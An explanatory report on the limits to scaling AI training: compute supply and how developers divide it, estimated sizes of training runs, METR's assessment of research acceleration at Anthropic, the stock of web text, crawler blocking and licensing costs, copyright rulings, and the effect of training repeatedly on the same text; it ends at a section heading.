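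Because the industry is growing so fast, even these short delays mean that a large share of AI chips is not yet in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had tripled during that year. With a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, 16 million were running, and with two quarters, only 12 million. On those assumptions, between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold was not yet in use.

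Some parts of the supply chain expand slowly even when companies spend more. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging step that joins them, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips. If memory is short, extra spending may raise its price rather than the output of chips. The chips also need electricity. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and a site with its buildings and chips ready may still be waiting for a power connection.

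The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. For a developer that rents its computing, a rise of that size cancels most of a year's improvement in performance per dollar.

The number of chips at a single site also matters, because training is most efficient when chips can exchange results quickly. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer with the same number of chips spread across ten sites can serve customers well but will find it harder to train one very large model.

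### Who uses the chips

At the end of 2025, frontier developers, including the groups inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30%.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its disclosed data-centre power, 1.9 gigawatts |
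| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One known Amazon site, plus an OpenAI memo |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Its two Memphis sites, plus smaller ones |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under 2 million | Slightly under half of Google's chips |
| Meta's frontier group | Roughly 1 million | About half of Meta's chips |
| World | 12–16 million | Chip sales, less a delay for installation |

Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest, since both companies also use the same kinds of chips for other things. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Gemini. Meta runs large recommendation models for Facebook and Instagram. A hyperscaler can therefore double its capital spending without giving its frontier researchers twice as many chips.

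OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's. It about quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, because its data-centre power roughly tripled each year and newer chips do more work per watt. The world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% of that total and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. Quadrupling each year would then require the whole industry's capex, already close to $1 trillion, to rise about 2.7-fold a year.

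A developer then has to divide its chips among several uses. Some answer users' requests, which is called inference. Researchers use others for experiments, such as testing new methods and training small models to predict how a large one will turn out. The rest are available for the final training run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing went on inference, which left a little over half for training and experiments combined. The final run is only a small part of that remainder. For example, training GPT-4.5 cost about a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

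Training models and serving customers compete for the same hardware. If customers are waiting for capacity, a developer that trains on a cluster for three months loses three months of sales, in addition to paying for electricity and wear. Stronger demand therefore makes it more expensive to train on the current cluster, but also helps pay for the next one.

If a developer's computing capacity quadruples every year, its largest training run can grow fivefold a year only if the share of capacity devoted to that run grows by 25% a year. In 2025, OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its capacity to its largest run than it had the year before.

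### The pause of 2024 and 2025

Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and for more than a year afterwards competing models used similar amounts. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through problems at length before answering. That autumn, journalists wrote that scaling was dead, because companies were reportedly gaining too little from further increases in pretraining.

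GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the headlines when it came out in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest model yet, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thought OpenAI considered it worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, possibly at a similar scale to GPT-4.5. GPT-5 followed in August and used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although another hundredfold increase would have taken it above 10^27 FLOP.

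Part of You's explanation for the pause is that OpenAI had too few chips to spare. It had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. He says that using close to half its chips for that long would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also had to serve users and run experiments. At the time, xAI's Colossus was probably the only site that could have hosted such a run on its own.

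Hundredfold increases in computing were also becoming harder to keep on schedule. One every two years requires ten times as much computing each year, which is unrealistic in You's view. One every three years requires nearly five times as much each year, which is still faster than OpenAI's capacity has been growing.

In the meantime, reasoning training let developers improve models with less compute than larger training runs would have needed, which helped while chips were scarce. Epoch AI's data suggest that progress did not slow when training runs stopped growing. The best score on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

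xAI went on making its runs larger, with less to show for it than the compute would suggest. Reviewers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker methods by spending more. If so, Grok 4 is poor evidence about what a run of that size could achieve with better methods, though it does show that size alone was not enough to win.

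The chip shortage explains the pause better than an end to scaling does, because plans for large runs returned as the shortage eased. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A 200,000-chip run that would have taken 40% of its chips in January would have taken about 12% in December. A larger base model also became attractive again as the cost of reasoning training approached that of pretraining. Epoch AI's researchers warned that reasoning training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

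### How large the 2026 runs were

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how large the newest training runs are, and the sizes of some older runs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the hardware suggests about four times as much. The midpoints of the ranges behind the cost estimate are about 63,000 H100s and 122 days. Running at 40% of their peak speed for that long, those chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

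When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they work on each answer.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
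|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6–2.6 × 10^26 | Two methods that disagree |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Largest known run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About 1.3 × 10^27 | Informal, from a guess at the cluster |

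The training compute estimate for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model when it came out, depends on what hardware Anthropic could have assembled by late 2025. If it had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, a 90-day run at 8-bit precision and 40% of the peak rate would use 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. At 16-bit precision, where an H100 runs half as fast, the total would be half that. Sixty days at 30% of the 8-bit peak gives 6 × 10^26, and 120 days at 50% gives 2 × 10^27. A training run has therefore probably exceeded 10^27 FLOP, but this kind of estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

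You had expected no such run until 2027, so he may have been slightly too cautious. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will publish a model trained on at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A developer's statement can resolve the question or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI. If a developer keeps its figures secret and outside estimates are too uncertain to publish, a model could pass the threshold without settling the question.

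Even 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimate for Mythos 5, would be below the trend of fivefold growth a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 3, and about 4 × 10^27 for June 2026, three times the estimate for Mythos 5. If the Mythos 5 estimate is right and there was no larger undisclosed run, the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and Mythos 5.

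Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The fivefold figure therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well but is much less certain for the period since, when capex grew fastest.

### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Models still improved quickly in 2026, and at first a burst of training compute seemed a possible reason. In May, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well on long tasks, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump might have come from an increase in compute too large to sustain. Todd doubted that AI was yet making researchers productive enough to speed up progress by much.

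Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including training compute and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

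If Anthropic kept enlarging its training runs at the old rate, compute would still have contributed as much to the rate of progress as before. METR ruled out a faster increase in compute as the explanation for the additional progress. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

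The estimated acceleration of 1.9 is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

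Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The finding about training compute deserves more trust than the 80% figure, because METR saw the compute figures directly but had to infer how much AI had helped.

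METR's finding also leaves out a second way in which computing could speed up progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers whom AI has made more productive have more ideas to test, so a company would want to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

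Labour here includes work done by AI. To produce a 1.9-fold speed-up alone, labour would have to rise about 3.2-fold. If research compute rose by the same factor as labour, each would need to rise only 1.9-fold, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

His argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its research computing in this way. That would have been a sensible choice, but the formula can't show that Anthropic made it. If Anthropic did, money explains more of the acceleration than METR's finding about training compute suggests, because the company would have been buying progress through thousands of experiments that don't increase the size of its largest run.

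## How much text exists and who may use it

Under the square-root rule, if training compute grows fivefold a year, training needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. Nature reported in December 2024 that usable text on the internet grows by less than 10% a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need all the usable text that people have put online.

### Estimating the size of the web

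*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text exists and when training runs would use it up. The figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from the 2024 version, which redid the estimate.

The estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index. Google doesn't publish that number, but it reports how many results it has for a given word. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a representative sample of the web, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The full calculation used 100 words, from very common to rare, and a large collection of cleaned web pages as the sample. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

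At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the index holds about 510 trillion tokens. Much of that is advertising, boilerplate or copies of other pages, so the researchers counted only the part good enough for training. A model can learn from the same text more than once, and they judged that this makes the stock equivalent to two to five times as much text used once. After both adjustments, the effective stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

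These figures imply that about 12% to 30% of the indexed text is worth using. That leaves 60 trillion to 150 trillion unique tokens, and developers can bring the total to 300 trillion by repeating them.

The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about two. It is based on the result counts that Google supplies to other software, and the counts on Google's ordinary search page are only about half as large. The method may also undercount text in languages other than English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts the English share of the web at about 20%. If the observatory is right and the method does undercount other languages, the total could be up to 2.25 times as large.

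Developers also may not be able to collect everything Google has indexed. Common Crawl has about 75 billion distinct pages, less than a third of the median estimate for Google's index. If those pages are typical, a developer that relied on Common Crawl alone would have an effective stock of about 90 trillion tokens.

### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future training datasets in two ways. One was to extend the past trend, which was growth of about 2.5-fold a year according to O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*. The other was to take a forecast of training compute and calculate how much text a compute-optimal model would need. By the 6ND rule, at 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of text is

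D = √(20C / 6)

The two projections stay close until about 2030. After that the compute-based one slows, because money, power and chip production limit how large training runs can become. The researchers weighted the two projections equally.

"Will we run out of data?" allows for growth in the stock of text. At 7% a year, the rate estimated in the paper's 2022 version, 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 390 trillion in 2028. In the paper's median forecast, the largest training dataset is as large as the stock that year, at around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP of training compute.

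Epoch AI estimates, with an 80% interval, that AI training will use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much text exists. The top of the range for the stock is ten times the bottom, and datasets growing at these rates take two and a half to three years to grow tenfold.

### Why text did not run out in 2024

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Its summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives median dates for this of early 2024 from the compute projection and mid-2024 from the historical trend.

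The researchers counted text as high-quality if it had passed some kind of human check, as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and web pages recommended by readers had. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, papers and public computer code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. This gave a total stock of about 9 trillion words, or 12 trillion tokens.

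The forecast of demand was very accurate. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 after training them on 15 trillion tokens, a dataset that passed the estimated stock almost exactly when predicted. But developers went on to use larger datasets, which was possible because the supply was much larger than estimated.

One study published in 2023 found that carefully filtered ordinary web pages can train better models than curated collections do. Developers therefore did not need books and papers for half of their data, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Another study that year found that developers could train models on the same text several times with little loss, which added a further factor of two to five. Together these changes raise a stock of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, not far below the current central estimate.

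Data proved more plentiful than forecast in 2022, mainly because developers learned to make better use of existing text. This gain is hard to repeat, because a developer that already filters the whole web and trains on the best of it several times cannot get another tenfold increase the same way.

Despite the dates they projected, the researchers in 2022 saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Their projections assumed that nobody would find major ways to use data more efficiently, an assumption they called unrealistic.

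### How much text models have used

Companies that release their models for anyone to download usually say how many tokens they trained them on. *List of large language models* gives the figure for Google's PaLM, and Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes those for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The later figures come from the developers' reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). For Kimi K2.5, Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) quotes Moonshot's report.

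| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 768 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen 2.5 | September 2024 | Up to 18 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
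| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | About 30 trillion, including K2's text and some images |
| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, the largest datasets grew 52-fold in about four years, or 2.7-fold a year. They doubled again by the spring of 2025 with Llama 4 Scout, but no later model in the table used more data. This could be an early sign that data is becoming scarce, or it could reflect tight computing budgets. DeepSeek, for example, trained its largest V4 model with only about 10^25 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Claude Mythos 5.

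These totals can overstate how much human writing a model was trained on. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion, and models had written or rewritten more than 8 trillion of the tokens in that mix. If the sample had the same proportions as the mix, about 10 trillion of its tokens were human text.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable figures for their newest models, so we can only infer them. If the estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 is right, a dense, compute-optimal model trained with that much compute would need about 66 trillion tokens. A sparse one could need more than twice as many.

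### When one run would need all of it

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 21 times the estimate for Mythos 5. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that level in about 1.9 years, in the spring of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave a similar date in 2024, although they started from a different point.

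If the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the limit is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the trend reaches around the end of 2026, half a year after Mythos 5. If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, the limit is 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which the trend reaches 3.4 years after Mythos 5. Doubling the stock delays reaching the limit by only about ten months, because a compute-optimal run with twice the data uses four times the compute.

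Slower growth in training runs would also delay it. If training runs grow 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate at which the largest runs grew between GPT-4 and Mythos 5, the central date moves to the autumn of 2028.

These dates assume that developers use the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. Developers that overtrain their models use far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Meta, which trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the same size of Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

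Sparse models also need more text for the same compute. If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, the run that uses a stock of D tokens takes

C = 6D² / r

so multiplying r by ten lowers the limit on compute tenfold. The table applies the formula to 300 trillion tokens. The ratios for the two generic sparse models are rough, since they combine results from experiments at much smaller scales.

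| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens | Time after Mythos 5, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.9 years |
| Dense, overtrained fivefold | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.9 years |
| Sparse, one in 8 parameters active | 120 | 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.8 years |
| Sparse, one in 30 parameters active | 240 | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.3 years |
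| Same ratio as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 670 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | Already passed |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model trained on a much smaller budget, so the last row does not mean that text has run out. But a developer that kept the same ratio in a run the size of Mythos 5 would need about 380 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the effective stock. It would have to use more active parameters instead, which would make the model cost more to run.

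Villalobos and colleagues thought that fivefold overtraining was a reasonable guess for frontier models and that it would use up the stock a year earlier. Epoch AI also modelled how developers could maximise profit and found that overtraining by as much as 100-fold could make sense, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Frontier models overtrained that much would have used up the stock by 2025. Nothing developers have disclosed suggests that this happened, probably because it is too expensive for the largest models.

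In an informal projection for 2028, training a sparse model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP and one parameter in 30 active would ideally use 900 trillion tokens. A developer is assumed to have at most 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps only half of them text, so the model would be short of data by a factor of 4.5. The developer could compensate by training on the data about twice and using about twice the otherwise ideal number of active parameters.

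Much of that shortfall depends on the design of the model. The projection starts from 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, a figure based on Meta's experiments for Llama 3, and then multiplies it by six for sparsity. Starting from 20 instead reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 3.2. A dense model with the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter would need about 260 trillion tokens, or 1.3 times the assumed supply. But giving up sparsity to save data would produce a worse model for the same compute.

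### Private text, speech and video

A lot of human writing never appears in a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. These figures are very rough. To get the platform figure, the researchers estimated the text on four large sites, divided each estimate by the site's share of internet traffic, and averaged the results, which ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens.

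Adding both sources to a high estimate for the indexed web gives about three quadrillion tokens, which would postpone the limit by about a year and a half. Pablo Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much data would allow only about three more years of scaling.

No single developer could use all of it. Meta, Google and other companies each control a part, and many of their users expected nobody else to read what they wrote. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even Meta, which owns it, cannot normally read them. Short posts and private chat are probably also worse training material than good web pages. The reserve is therefore likely to help particular companies with particular products, but much less likely to double the text available to every developer.

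Spoken language adds relatively little to the supply of text, even though people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. If someone spoke at a normal pace throughout every video, ten years of uploads would contain roughly 20 trillion to 35 trillion tokens of speech, about a tenth of the effective stock of text. The real amount must be smaller because many videos contain music or silence.

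Images and video could add more, but nobody knows how much they help a language model. Villalobos and colleagues assume that an image, or a second of video, carries as much information as 30 tokens of text. They therefore estimate that the world's images amount to a few hundred trillion tokens and all online video to around one quadrillion, but multiplying their own inputs for video gives about four quadrillion. Even at that higher figure, the video would last developers less than two years after they used up the private reserve of two quadrillion tokens, assuming they could use both in full.

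Unlike text, video is easy to produce in enormous quantities. If all the image sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they could produce about a thousand times as much video as the web contained. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from its text. He took this as a reason to train on more than language, but his comparison does not measure how many tokens of text a video can replace. Villalobos was "not very hopeful" about replacing text with specialised scientific data such as genomes.

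### Sites that block crawlers

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites and copy their contents. A site can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in its robots.txt file. In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an audit of these restrictions in three widely used web datasets. Among the highest-quality and most heavily used sources, the share of tokens that crawlers were not supposed to collect rose from under 3% in 2023 to 20–33% a year later, according to Nature.

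The restricted share of all text was much lower. In C4, one of the three datasets, the audit found that robots.txt fully restricted about 5% of tokens. Large sites with active editors were much more likely to block crawlers than the many small sites that make up most of the web.

If developers lost a third of the effective stock of text, the dense, compute-optimal training run that needs all the remaining text would come about six months sooner. Losing 5% would bring it forward by about three weeks. Losing only the best sources would probably do more harm than their share of tokens suggests, because developers would have to replace good writing with worse.

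Blocking also does little to protect text that developers already have. O'Brien notes that some owners closed their sites after companies had taken the contents without paying. A developer with an old copy of the web would lose access mainly to new writing, which adds less than a tenth to the stock of text each year. New writing matters more for products that answer questions about current events, which is one reason news publishers can still charge for it.

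Site owners have since adopted stronger methods, because a crawler can ignore robots.txt. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can refuse the crawler's request. In July 2025 it said that more than a million customers had turned on its tool for blocking AI crawlers since September 2024, and it made blocking the default for new sites. Cloudflare counted customers, not the amount of text on their sites, so its figure cannot be compared directly with the 2024 audit.

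Cloudflare also began testing a system for paid crawling, in which the site owner sets a price and a crawler must pay it to get a page. To illustrate, collecting the estimated 250 billion pages in Google's index would cost $250 million at a tenth of a cent a page and $2.5 billion at one cent. The largest developers could afford even the higher price, and they could use the same copy for many models.

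### What developers pay for text

Owners of large collections usually negotiate directly with AI companies. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's agreement with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Some of these contracts also let the AI company show the publisher's articles to its users, so the price covers more than training.

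Books cost much more per word. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per title for three years of use. The author and the publisher would split the money equally.

Anthropic's settlement with authors implies a price of the same order. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It compensates authors for past copying and does not license their books for future models, so the $3,000 figure is only a rough guide to the price of a licence.

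The table converts these prices to a common unit, assuming 100,000 words per book and using Villalobos and colleagues' rough estimate of 600 billion tokens for Reddit.

| Agreement | Price | Equivalent for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | $60 million a year | $100 million a year |
| Anthropic's settlement | $3,000 a book, paid once | $22.5 billion |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years | $37.5 billion |

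Forum posts and books differ in quality, but the gap of more than a hundredfold also reflects who can license them. Reddit can license millions of users' writing in one contract, while book licences usually require individual authors' agreement.

### What the courts have decided

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use serves a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. AI companies argue that a model learns from text much as a person does. Copyright owners reply that the companies are copying their work to build products that compete with it.

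Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train on books and to scan printed books the company had bought. He did not extend this to the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company settled that part of the case.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors suing the company had presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He also wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Other authors could therefore win with better evidence.

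Alsup's distinction greatly affects what developers would pay for books. A trillion tokens is about 7.5 million books of 100,000 words each. If buying and scanning a used copy cost $20, which is a guess, they would cost $150 million in total. At the settlement's $3,000 a book, they would cost $22.5 billion. While scanning remains legal, developers have little reason to pay close to $3,000 for a book they can buy second-hand.

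The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on 29 September 2026 that it was not fair use for the AI company ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing legal research service. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, The Rio Times reports, so the ruling does not settle whether developers may train language models on copyrighted text. But the ruling does make it riskier to train on a company's material in order to compete directly with that company.

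### Less text or more expensive text

So far, access restrictions seem to have raised the price of text much more than they have reduced the supply. The largest disclosed datasets more than doubled in size in the year after the blocking measured in the 2024 audit. Licence fees are also small compared with spending on compute. The three annual payments above, to Reddit, News Corp and The New York Times, total about $135 million, while OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The $1.5 billion settlement is about 1% of the $131 billion Anthropic held before its share sale.

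Developers often don't describe their sources, which weakens the evidence for this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models against a fixed list of disclosure requirements. Of the 27 whose developers had released the weights but little else, 23 met the requirement for the amount of data, but only five met it for how developers acquired the data, and one for which public datasets they used. Meta named its sources for the first Llama model and the share of text from each, but its later reports gave only broader descriptions.

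Datasets could therefore grow even as they lost good sources. A developer could stop collecting from blocked news sites, add more filtered web pages or synthetic text, and still report a higher total. It could also ignore the blocks, and its published documents would rarely show whether it had.

Higher prices have probably reduced the amount of text available to people with less money. Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most if only large companies can afford text. A fee that barely affects OpenAI or Google could exclude a university or a small developer.

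A court ruling could still make training text scarce as well as more expensive. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). If courts required licences for all copyrighted training text, the effect would depend on the price. Licensing 60 trillion to 150 trillion different tokens at Reddit's rate would cost $6 billion to $15 billion a year, which the largest companies could pay. At the rate in Anthropic's settlement, the same tokens would cost $1.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion, and developers would have to do without most of the text.

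## Training several times on the same text

A developer that cannot get more text can train for more than one epoch, or full pass, on the text it has. Most early large language models were trained on each passage only once. Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, was an exception and kept improving through 4.25 epochs. But Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues pointed out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that nobody had trained a matching model on fresh text, so it was hard to tell how much the repetition had hurt performance.

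### How repetition does harm

A model can predict a new passage only from patterns it has learned elsewhere. If it trains on the passage again, it can also use memorised details that don't help it predict any other text, such as which name followed a particular phrase.

Researchers check for overfitting by setting some text aside and measuring the loss on it. When a model overfits after too many epochs, its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on the held-out text rises. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its held-out loss fell to a low of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose steadily over the remaining 84.

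### A formula for repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They wanted to know how much fresh text a given amount of repetition could replace, and arrived at this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and e is about 2.718. R*, estimated from the experiments at 15.4, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

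The formula is based on the assumption that each repetition is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. An R* of 15.4 corresponds to a loss of about 6% each time, so the first repetition is worth 94% as much as fresh text, the second 88% and the third 83%. The formula is a smooth approximation to the sum of these values.

For four epochs over a trillion tokens, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, so the effective data is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or about 3.7 trillion tokens.

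| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of the unique text | Average value of a repeated token, compared with a fresh one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | Close to zero |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes over 44 billion tokens and another with a single pass over 178 billion tokens. The model trained on repeated text finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher. They also found that mixing in code could double the effective amount of text, even when the tests contained no code.

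Multiplying the 300-trillion-token estimate of the stock of human text by these gains would count the first few epochs twice, because the estimate already allows for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues based that allowance on the same 2023 experiments, but left out larger gains that would need an impractical number of epochs. By the formula, training a little over three times on 100 trillion good unique tokens yields about 300 trillion effective tokens. Sixteen epochs would raise the total to about 1,060 trillion, which is 10.6 times the number of unique tokens but 3.5 times the estimate.

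The larger multiples are also less reliable. Under the formula, repetition can become worthless but never harmful, so Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which extra epochs had clearly made the model worse. They note that the formula predicts far too low a loss for such models, including some trained for 44 epochs.

### When repeated text loses half its value

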